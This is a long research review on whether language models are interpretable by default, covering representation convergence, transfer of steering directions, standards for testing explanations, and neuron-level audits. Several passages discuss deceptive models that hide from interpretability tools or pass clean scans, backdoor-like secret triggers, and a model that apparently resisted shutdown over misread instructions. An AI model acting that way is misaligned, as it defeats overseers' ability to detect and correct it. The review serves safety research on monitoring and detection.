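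One commenter replied that evolution works by small changes, so other forms of intelligence might be hard to evolve even if engineers could build them. Another pointed out that evolution did not select for readable brains. If they are right, the evidence from animals counts for little, and the remaining evidence is the programmers' failure. The first commenter also suggested that success might look like a hand-written ChatGPT with a chess engine for chess, an algebra package for algebra, and a long list of facts. Changing the entry that says penguins live in Antarctica would change every poem and answer about penguins to match. People could never write that much code, but the commenter wondered whether an algorithm could generate it.

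1a3orn argues that if general intelligence does need a connectionist design, matrices of numbers multiplied in a fixed order are the easiest known version to study. The units in a more brain-like network would fire asynchronously, which almost always makes a system harder to interpret. If the weights were physical properties of an analogue device, even reading the strength of one connection could be a massive undertaking.

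One commenter objected that the comparison rests on intuition, because nobody has an equally capable asynchronous network to try interpreting, and that the timing might be a detail people could ignore. This commenter preferred designs that separate a model of the world from a function that assigns value to outcomes, because people would at least know which part was which, even if both were inscrutable. Another reader accepted the claim about matrices and found it alarming. If every neighbouring design is harder to read, the next change of architecture will probably make systems less readable, and AI systems may help design it.

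1a3orn's third argument is that large models are hard to read because of what they have learned. Text can be about anything real, possible or impossible, so any system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to contain an understanding of the entire world. 1a3orn predicts with high confidence that such a system would be hard to read at first, whatever its design.

The modular addition network supports this, since it too consists of trained matrices, and its simple task left it readable. But structure also matters, because the five artificial features that Elhage and colleagues represented in only two dimensions would not have needed to overlap in a wider network. A commenter who agreed that inherently readable alternatives seem doomed argued similarly that large models are hard to take apart partly because of superposition and other messy representations. Researchers such as Cammarata, who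 think that networks are "already clean", would dispute how messy the representations are.

To show that progress is possible, 1a3orn lists successes, including neurons for Pokémon and Catholicism, an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a maze-solving agent that researchers could redirect by changing one activation. One of the maze researchers replied that this oversold the result, because in many mazes they could send the agent to only about half of the locations. The essay also compares today's researchers with an astronomer in 1600 who finds Tycho Brahe's tables inscrutable, shortly before Kepler used them to find his laws. Kepler succeeded because a few short laws describe how planets move, but if 1a3orn is right that a language model is complicated because the world is, researchers shouldn't expect to find such a short description of the model.

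The essay is therefore a good argument against waiting for a more readable kind of AI, but it gives weaker support to the claim that current AI is readable enough. 1a3orn acknowledges this, and writes that the conclusion may be "very bad news" for anyone who is pessimistic about interpretability and expects powerful AI soon.

### Reading a strong model through a weaker one

Another reason for optimism is that different networks may learn similar representations. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow and train on more data, whether they learn from text, images or sound. If this is true, a network's concepts depend mostly on the world and less on the details of its training, so they are less likely to be alien to humans. Researchers could also study a small model thoroughly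 and apply the results to a large one.

The simplest way to carry results over is to fit a linear map between the activations of the two models. Researchers run both on the same texts and look for a matrix $P$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx h_{\text{small}}P + b$$

A concept stored along direction $v$ in the small model should then lie along $vP$ in the large one.

Much of the evidence for convergence came from comparing image models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions and found each image's ten nearest neighbours according to an image model, and each caption's ten nearest according to a language model. If three of the ten match, that pair scores 0.3. Stronger language models matched image models more closely.

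*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some common measures of similarity between models rise with the models' width and depth even when the data are unrelated. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairs and measured the score that chance would produce. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours to the larger pattern of which items are connected, but weakens when the distances between items must also agree.

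Even the neighbours agree only roughly. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, and the agreement score between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car, but in a large one the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The scores for two language models, or two image models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. This result is encouraging, and it is more relevant to someone who wants to use one language model to help read another.

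Researchers have also tested the idea directly by moving interpretability tools between language models. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that a linear map with an offset links the internal representations of models of different sizes, and tested this by using directions from small models to steer large ones. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved whole sparse autoencoders from small models to larger relatives. The transferred autoencoders worked worse than ones trained on the large model, but using them as a starting point for further training reduced the computation needed by 30 to 50 per cent. Directions that switch a model's answers into another language transferred well for some languages and badly for others.

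Different families of models also share features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single sparse autoencoder trained on activations from four families, which were first translated into a shared space. The autoencoder left 13 to 15 per cent of the variation in those four families' activations unexplained, and only 11 per cent in a fifth family it was not trained on.

The largest of these tests is by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, who moved tools between 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One tool was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. They measured success as

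$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the refusal rate without steering, and the other two are the rates with the carried direction and with the large model's own. If the model's own direction raises refusals from 0 to 80 per cent and the carried one raises them to 40, $R$ is 50 per cent.

With a map fitted on ordinary questions, $R$ averaged 54 per cent. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the map's data raised it to 102 per cent, so the carried direction worked as well as the model's own. A direction from a model with 1 billion parameters steered one with 70 billion just as effectively. But a map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a tool transfers when the map's data cover the kind of text the tool operates on. The texts need no labels, but researchers have to know which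 kinds to include. To carry over a lie detector, they would need examples of situations like those in which the large model would lie, and they may not know what those are.

There is also an algebraic limit, which Chen and colleagues point out for their autoencoders. If the small model's stream has 2,000 numbers and the large one's has 8,000, every direction $vP$ lies in a subspace of at most 2,000 dimensions. A transferred autoencoder cannot detect anything in the other 6,000 dimensions until someone trains it further on the large model. Those dimensions could well contain the concepts that only the large model has, which are the ones a human reader is least likely to know.

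Similar representations don't guarantee similar computations either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.875 between models before the layers where the models settle on an output, and 0.274 after those layers. Usama and Chang expect findings about how models process input or recall facts to carry over from one model to another, but they expect most findings about reasoning in late layers not to. They also found that some of the information present in several models had little effect on the models' answers. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem for refusal by changing the models' behaviour, but they used their directions for correctness and sentiment only to read information from the models.

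*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar structure cannot explain why an internal state represents one thing and not another. For example, a direction might separate true answers from false ones in two models but actually track what people commonly say. It would transfer from one model to the other, but labeling it "truth" would be wrong in both.

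### Easier than a brain

Brains are the only other systems of comparable ability that people have tried to interpret, and progress has been slow. Olah hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already know how to study circuits. According to Hubinger, part of the pitch was that they would find experiments much easier to run on AI systems.

Neuroscientists can record single cells in only a small part of a living human brain, but someone with a language model's weights can record every activation for every token. They can rerun a sentence under the same conditions and get the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences, whereas a brain has changed by the second trial. They can also replace one representation, leave everything else alone, and then undo the change. In the Dallas example, they could swap the representation of Texas for one of California and see whether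 the answer changes to Sacramento. The Human Brain Project, whose failure Park used as a warning for interpretability, had no such access to its subject.

Even with this access, switching off one part of a network can mislead researchers when other parts compensate, as can happen in a brain. Networks are also at a disadvantage because AI companies replace their models every few months, while the visual system of a mouse will be much the same in twenty years. The value of a finding about a network therefore depends heavily on how well it transfers to new models.

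*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the Platonic hypothesis to brains. If brains also share the common representation, larger and better models should resemble brain activity more closely. Such a trend would be evidence that models don't develop alien concepts, at least up to human ability. Gröger and colleagues note that the choice of similarity measure can change which models look most like the brain, and that fits with many dimensions can inflate the scores, so the trend would need to be measured carefully.

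The experimental advantages also depend on having the weights. Outside researchers can only send text to most of the strongest models, so they cannot record or edit those models' activations.

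## What would count as a revolutionary advance

A claim to have made networks readable means little unless it has passed a test it could have failed. An advance counts as revolutionary if it passes a test that present methods fail, and if passing lets people do something with a model that they could not safely do before. It doesn't have to involve a new idea. If steady improvement turns out to be enough to pass such a test, large systems are interpretable by default.

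### A network that has learned nothing

At a minimum, an interpretability method should find no explanation when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and nominally asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content. It tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

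Suppose someone searches a million features in a network for one that is active when the model lies, using a test that gives a false alarm once in ten thousand tries. About a hundred features will pass by chance. Méloux and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, classifiers trained on activations, and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations for networks whose weights are still random. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error, and to compare it with explicit alternative explanations.

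Passing this test changes very little. It only means that a result is worth a second look.

### Testing a single explanation

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging an explanation of a particular behaviour. The examples in the last column apply them to the circuit that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

| Dimension | What researchers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method gives each part matches the effect of changing that part | The part with the highest score affects the answer most |
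| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the parts account for | The circuit matters for most questions about state capitals |
| Stability | Whether the result survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed | Rewording the question leads to the same circuit |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Switching the circuit off spoils capitals but not French grammar |
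| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model | Readers can say which questions the model will get wrong |

Necessity and sufficiency come from two experiments. Let $M$ be the model's score on the behaviour, such as the share of capitals it gets right. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{circuit off}}}{M_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit alone}}}{M_{\text{full}}}$$

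Suppose the full model gets 80 per cent right, the circuit alone gets 72, and the model without the circuit gets 8. Sufficiency and necessity are then both 0.9. If the model without the circuit still gets 60, sufficiency stays at 0.9 but necessity falls to 0.25. The circuit can perform the task, but so can something else in the network that the explanation omits.

It is easy to overlook specificity, meaning whether an edit to a model changes only what it was meant to change. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had changed the model's knowledge of the tower's location. But Nanda told Wiblin about later work on bugs that such edits can cause. If someone mentions loving the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may answer Rome. Nanda's explanation is that the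 edit can overpower the old record without deleting it. Attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge also often only suppress it, and anyone with full control of the model can recover that knowledge fairly easily.

An explanation that did well on all five dimensions would let developers fix a fault and expect the fix to last. Barez and colleagues admit that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, that studies with human readers are slow and expensive, and that a method may do well on factual recall but badly on reasoning.

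### Putting the explanation in the network's place

Gao's two measures in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* are stricter. In both, researchers change the network in ways that should be harmless if the explanation is right, then check whether the network still works.

One way to test a claimed circuit is to replace the output of every part of the model outside it, usually with that part's average output, and see whether the behaviour survives. The result depends heavily on which texts researchers average over. Suppose all the test questions ask for the capital of an American state, and some part outside the circuit contributes "the answer is an American city". Its output is nearly the same for every question, so averaging over those questions preserves the contribution, and the circuit seems to work on its own. Averaging over all kinds of text removes the contribution. Gao's team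 used this stricter test in its work on sparse-weight networks, which it trained to have few connections.

Gao says that even this is weaker than full causal scrubbing, in which researchers also swap activations inside the circuit wherever the explanation implies that the swap makes no difference. For example, if one part carries only the name of the state, replacing its activation from a sentence about Dallas with one from a sentence about Houston should still produce the answer Austin. If the model does worse after the swap, that part was carrying information the explanation left out.

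The other measure tests written explanations of features, such as "active on cities in Texas". A person or a second model uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation at every token of a text. Researchers then replace the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. If the real activation is 6 on "Dallas" and 2 on "Houston", but the prediction is 4 for both, the effect on the network's output shows whether the difference mattered.

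The usual check on a sparse autoencoder is much easier to pass, because the reconstruction uses the features' real activations, not their labels. In the discussion of Nanda's *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one participant warns that the exact values of those activations could contain a lot of information that nobody has understood.

According to Gao, every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can come up with. Those measures can't show which of two methods is better, so researchers start with weaker ones and try to work up to stronger ones. Gao sees an incentive problem, because a team that meets a stricter standard may end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than the last one, which nobody wants to write a paper about. His own team's results cover only selected circuits, and he says neurons picked at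 random from the same networks are generally much harder to understand. He thinks good measures could lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

Another participant in the discussion of Nanda's post said that passing the strictest version would remove the need to prove the original model honest. If people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1 per cent, where a deception circuit might be. Someone replied that they agreed in principle, but estimated that existing explanations covered no more than about 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of a model they address. The participant who had warned about smuggling also worried that the 99.9 per cent would include a very long list of small rules of thumb, and that nobody knows what might emerge when they combine.

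A working substitute would still be the clearest case of a revolutionary advance, because developers could deploy the thing they had read.

### What a small rise in loss costs

Whether 99.9 per cent is nearly everything depends on the unit. Researchers who insert an explanation into a model often report the share of loss recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

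Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. Setting one layer's activations to zero raises the loss to 10, and inserting the explanation instead raises it to 2.058. The explanation has recovered 99.3 per cent of the loss, but almost any explanation would score well when compared with a model so badly damaged. Gao has called such figures "misleadingly big".

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, converts the damage into lost training compute, and Gao supports the idea. The conversion needs a curve that relates loss to compute. As an illustration, suppose loss falls as compute $C$ to the power 0.05:

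$$L(C) = k\,C^{-0.05}$$

The rise from 2.0 to 2.058 is 2.9 per cent. To raise the loss by that much, compute has to shrink by a factor of

$$1.029^{1/0.05} = 1.029^{20} \approx 1.8$$

So the model with the explanation inserted predicts text about as well as a model trained with a little over half the compute.

Real text is partly unpredictable, which puts a floor $E$ under the loss. Compute can reduce only the part above the floor:

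$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-0.05}$$

The same rise of 0.058 is then a larger fraction of what compute can change, and the penalty grows.

| Floor | Loss above the floor, before and after | Equivalent cut in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 → 2.058 | 1.8 times |
| 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.058 | 3.1 times |
| 1.5 | 0.5 → 0.558 | 9 times |
| 1.7 | 0.3 → 0.358 | 34 times |

These hypothetical numbers only illustrate the method. The exponent matters as much as the floor. With an exponent of 0.15 and a floor of 1.5, the cut is about 2.1-fold instead of 9-fold. Nanda, replying to Bushnaq, said that finding the right curve is typically quite hard. The conversion is therefore better for comparing two explanations of the same model than for stating how good either one is.

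Bushnaq also estimated that, in real models, inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of 2024 into the residual stream at a single layer usually left the model performing like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits requires inserting several at once, which may lower performance further.

If the readable substitute for an AGI-scale system performs like a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, it may have only the abilities of earlier, much weaker systems, and the explanation may leave out whatever makes the new system worth worrying about. Preserving performance isn't enough either, since an exact copy of the network would do that without explaining anything. Gao therefore wants researchers to track both lost compute and how well they can explain when each feature activates.

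### From one part to the whole model

All these tests use texts that researchers have thought to try. A model that misbehaves only in a situation nobody can simulate could pass them all. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger arranges the field's problems in eight levels. He separates best-case understanding, where researchers choose a part of the model and work out what it does, from worst-case understanding, where they determine whether something exists anywhere in the model. He uses "deceptive model" to mean one that understands its training and goes along with it to look aligned, not just any model that can lie.

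| Level | What researchers could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explain most of the important parts of a trained model |
| 2 | Explain how and why those parts developed during training |
| 3 | Train on a tool's readings of those parts without making the readings false |
| 4 | Find out whether a non-deceptive model has a given property anywhere |
| 5 | Explain why training produced that property |
| 6 | Reliably train a non-deceptive model to have, or lack, such a property |
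| 7 | Detect deception as it develops, in a model that is trying to hide it |
| 8 | Train the deception away |

Hubinger expects partial progress on several levels at once, but thinks later levels depend on earlier ones. He sees no obstacle to level 1 except scale, which more researchers and automation could overcome. On that view, level 1 is likely to come by default. It would speed up other safety research, but deception could remain in the parts nobody had read, or in how the readable parts interact.

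At Level 3, developers could begin to act on what an interpretability tool shows them without making the tool unreliable. In 2022, Hubinger judged that there had been essentially no progress on this level. He suggested understanding training step by step. Someone who knows why a training step changed the tool's measurement can tell whether the model became easier to interpret or the step only exploited a flaw in the tool.

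Hubinger calls level 6 the tipping point, where solving alignment starts to look within reach. Tools at that level don't work on a deceptive model, but developers could use them early to train out something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead. This approach fails if a model can become deceptive some other way. He notes that a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and end up acting much like one with a long horizon.

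Level 7 is harder, in his view, because a deceptive model can think, while gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes small local changes that people can study. The model could resolve to behave well, and not to think about deception, until something very strange happened. It could do this without knowing how its thoughts were encoded. Hubinger acknowledges a case for the opposite order, since gradient descent has more direct access to the model's internals and usually far more compute.

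The step from level 5 to level 7 also creates a practical problem, because tools at levels 4 and 5 can be trusted only if the model isn't deceptive, and they can't establish that. A clean scan could come from an honest model or from a deceptive one that can produce clean scans.

### How reliable a detector has to be

Amodei's 2025 goal, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027, falls somewhere in the middle of this ladder. It goes well beyond explaining selected parts, but detecting "most" problems is less than a worst-case guarantee. His medical comparison, in which a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to check progress, would require more than the goal does. A second scan of a model is informative only if the treatment hasn't trained the model to look healthy, so the procedure needs the robustness that begins at level 3.

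Amodei gave no number for "reliably" or "most", so people will be able to dispute whether Anthropic met the goal. By December 2026 Lindsey's team had turned towards nearer-term safety work, and Lindsey was still calling for better monitors of internal activity and more evaluation of those monitors.

Nanda argues that neither interpretability nor tests of a model's outputs will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence unless the methods change fundamentally. His rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He once believed interpretability was the only realistic way to meet it, but now thinks he saw the flaws in output tests clearly and overlooked equally serious ones in interpretability. Researchers can't check their explanations of a network against a known correct answer, so they rely on indirect measures of varying quality. Networks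 also seem to contain many rare special cases and partly learned patterns alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner structure, but he isn't sure.

Even a detector that met the standard would be hard to certify. If it catches all $n$ independent test flaws, that shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its miss rate is below about $3/n$. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 test flaws without a miss, and showing one below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000. The test flaws would also have to resemble the flaws that real training produces, which nobody can guarantee.

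Nanda still thinks a moderately reliable detector would be "incredibly helpful". Wiblin suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people muddle through. Such a monitor would have an 81 per cent chance of catching a given concept on a given occasion. If the model used the concept on three occasions, and the misses were independent, the chance of catching it at least once would rise to almost 90 per cent. More occasions could not raise it above 90 per cent, because the monitor cannot detect the remaining tenth of concepts. To get past that limit, developers need a different kind of check that misses different things, which is why Nanda wants several imperfect safeguards in layers.

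Amodei and Nanda disagree about how big an advance a reliable detector would be. Amodei expects the current path of research to lead to one, while Nanda expects that building one will take a breakthrough, possibly with the help of AI systems.

### Three candidates and their tests

Developers could build networks that are easier to read. This sometimes happens by accident. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, and that ordinary architectural improvements raised the share to between 99 and 100 per cent, with no change in the model's size or training data. Deliberate designs, such as sparse-weight networks, give up some performance for readability, so researchers have to measure how much. This, too, can be expressed as extra compute. If a readable design needs ten times the compute to reach the same loss, few companies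 will use it for their largest models. Researchers should also choose the neurons they explain at random, from a competitive model, and test the explanations by simulation. Hubinger expects readable architectures to be an important part of the solution, but not enough on their own.

In automated labelling, AI systems write an explanation for every neuron or feature, so the work is not limited by the number of human readers. This counts as interpretability by default. But a complete set of labels proves nothing by itself, since a labeller can also write fluent labels for a random network. The labels would have to pass Gao's simulation test across all layers at once, with only a small loss of effective compute. One system should write the labels and a different one should predict activations from them, and people should be able to make the predictions too. Otherwise two copies of a model could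 pass the test with labels that only they can use.

The last candidate is a better instrument for investigators, such as a tool that traces circuits or translates activations into text. An investigator with the tool should find things that an equally skilled investigator without it misses, which can be difficult because simpler methods can work well. Nanda's team studied a model that seemed to resist being shut down while working through mathematics problems. They first read its chain of thought, which showed that it had misinterpreted its instructions as requiring it to finish the problems first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance disappeared, and they ended the project without using interpretability tools.

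A revolutionary tool would have to work even when a model's written reasoning contains no clues, for example when someone has secretly trained the model to hide a flaw. Barez and colleagues warn that a tool that turns activations into text may reconstruct the text the model was reading and guess the rest, so the tool should be compared with a good guesser who has seen only that text. The hardest test is to find the flaws that remain after developers have used the tool's findings to retrain the model.

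## Measurements of single neurons as models grow

The most direct way to test whether networks are interpretable by default is to check whether their individual neurons get easier or harder to understand as networks grow, without training a second network to interpret them. Much of the field had given up on this approach for language models when Cammarata revived it in an essay in October 2026. He had helped develop methods for studying single neurons at OpenAI, and had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail.

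### Why one neuron responds to several things

Under superposition, the grouping of concepts in a neuron is close to arbitrary, so a researcher who knows one of them can infer almost nothing about the others. Cammarata proposes a different explanation, recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect others during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

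These explanations make different predictions. Suppose there are 1,000 concepts, divided into 50 topics of 20. If a neuron responds to two concepts chosen at random, they will share a topic about 2 per cent of the time (19 in 999). If the second concept grew out of the first, the two should nearly always be related, and the steps between them should appear in order during training. Cammarata has watched neurons develop and reports that his explanation holds in every case he has examined.

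It is hard to decide which concepts count as related. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, reports that the researcher now thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. That may be right, and researchers can test it by checking whether the neuron responds to V shapes alone. But nobody listing related topics in advance would have put cats and cars together, and people who look for a connection afterwards can find one between most pairs of things. In a fair test, judges would also look for connections between randomly paired concepts, without knowing which pairs came from real neurons.

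Cammarata's correction of another classic example depends less on judgement. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in that combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that nothing uses the combination, so the circuit is not an example of superposition. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit with the structure they thought they had found. The correction removes a well-known piece of evidence for superposition in trained networks, though Elhage and colleagues' results on small artificial networks still show that training can produce it.

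Cammarata's experiment with size is a more direct test. If superposition were the cause, smaller networks should be harder to interpret, because they have fewer neurons for the same concepts. He trained versions of his improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The larger versions represented finer concepts, with separate neurons for specific cars where the smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds. Size affected readability much less than the architectural improvements, which had made nearly every neuron in the last layer easy to interpret. He thinks faults in the original architecture made its late layers overflow, and weak tools made the result look worse than it was.

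The original InceptionV1 has about 7 million parameters. Even if it were the smallest model in the family, the largest would have only about 2 billion, far fewer than a leading language model. The judgement that a neuron is "easily interpretable" is also Cammarata's own.

He and his colleagues also have to show that neurons are a better choice than the alternatives. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Each component usually combines many neurons. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and did better in a user study of how understandable they were. AlexNet dates from 2012, so its neurons may have faults that later architectures fixed.

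### Nine neuron poles out of ten

For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for dense models, in which every neuron runs on every token, and for mixtures of experts. In 2023 an automated project that he started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, but it used an older model and weaker tools, so the two figures don't show how much the networks themselves have changed.

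Counting by pole gives a more favourable result than counting by neuron. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive for ships and strongly negative for tax law. The neuron has two unrelated functions, but each pole has only one. It makes sense to separate the poles, since they have opposite effects on the model. But the claim that 90 per cent of neurons have one function is stronger than Cammarata's estimate.

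The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on text about other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Researchers would count one function for this neuron if they looked only at its strongest activations, but several related functions if they included the weaker ones. The tool used to study a neuron can also make its functions look less related than they are. In this case the tool looked only at earlier text, so it missed that many of the neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat".

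Cammarata acknowledges all this and thinks a single score matters little, but he kept a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one. From small samples, he estimates that closer to 97 per cent of the strong activations he has studied more closely are not arbitrary mixtures. Not being an arbitrary mixture is a weaker property than having one job, since a neuron with three related jobs would also qualify.

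His estimates are encouraging for someone who wants to know how a typical neuron works, but less so for someone looking for a hidden flaw. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, and by his estimates nobody understands 2 to 4 per cent of them, or 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

### Removing the weakest activations

The technical companion to the essay, by Tigges and colleagues, appeared in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and considered three ways neurons could have been impractical to study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might have extreme activations on texts too varied for any short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron is active and how strongly.

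Their first experiment measured how many activations the model needs. For each token, the router chooses experts that contain 4,096 neurons between them in each layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the others to zero. If $a_i$ is a neuron's activation, $w_i$ is its output vector and $S$ is the set of 320 neurons, this replaces the full sum with a much shorter one (leaving out the router's weighting of the experts):

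$$\sum_{i=1}^{4096} a_i w_i \;\approx\; \sum_{i \in S} a_i w_i$$

The procedure removed 92.2 per cent of these activations and raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. The researchers found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations.

By Bushnaq's conversion, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss could be equivalent to losing about half of the training compute or nearly all of it, depending on how much of the loss is unavoidable for any model. An average can also hide rare failures. If a model's average loss is 2.0, and removing the weak activations adds 2 to the loss on one token in a thousand and nothing to the rest, the average rises by only 0.002, or 0.1 per cent. Yet the model may have lost an ability it seldom uses. A model that deceives people only in rare circumstances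 could depend on activations that hardly affect the average.

Sparsity also doesn't make a network readable, because a small set of active neurons can be as hard to understand as a large one. The experiment shows that researchers can ignore most neurons at any one moment with modest damage, but they still have to find out what the rest do.

### Grouping a neuron's jobs and describing them

Tigges and colleagues looked for each neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later parts of the network use its output. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes", so activations on texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest had a few modes. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers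 agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Measuring modes by their causal effect makes sense for explaining ordinary behaviour, but it can make a dangerous mode look negligible. If a neuron responds to Colorado in 9,999 texts and to a secret trigger phrase in one, Colorado is its main mode, yet an auditor still needs to know about the trigger.

AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and described them in ordinary language. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways, including a detection test in which a second model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the passages that did not activate the neuron were random text.

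Random text is an easy comparison because a description that says "Colorado" will separate passages about Denver from recipes and football reports, even if the neuron also responds to Utah and Wyoming. The percentage would also mean much less in a search through ordinary text, where most neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 100 passages out of 100,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage. The judge finds 95 of the 100 but also wrongly selects 4,995 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it selects strongly activate the neuron.

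The simulation test is harder. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, in passages where the neuron is highly active, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real activations. They measured how much of the damage from switching off the neuron this repaired, compared with the most that could be repaired:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

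The result was 73 per cent. For example, if switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, the best possible repair might lower it by 0.008. A simulation with this score would lower it by about 0.006, which leaves the loss 0.004 higher than before the neuron was switched off. The test therefore shows that the descriptions contain information about how strongly a neuron responds, which the detection test cannot show.

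This work does not yet meet the standard that Leo Gao proposed, in which researchers simulate a whole network from its explanations. The 73 per cent figure concerns the damage from losing one neuron. When researchers simulate thousands of neurons at once, errors in one layer change what the next layer receives, so 73 per cent for each neuron may not be enough to keep the model working. The figure also covers only high activations, where the descriptions are most precise.

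In a final test, the agents wrote new texts to activate the neurons. These produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description has captured what a neuron responds to most strongly, because an agent with a wrong description would be unlikely to beat so many examples. It is weaker evidence that the description covers the neuron's rare modes. If an agent reads only "Colorado" in the description, it will write about Colorado and never discover that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

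### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, covers a research agent that costs $1,000 a month. Goodfire has also held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during those talks. Agreement from other researchers is therefore more valuable, though Goodfire's commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong.

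Some of that agreement came before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparsity had been one of the main reasons for training the autoencoders, since a description with fewer active parts is easier to follow. They then traced circuits of neurons using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each neuron would change the output, so their method doesn't need a second network such as an autoencoder.

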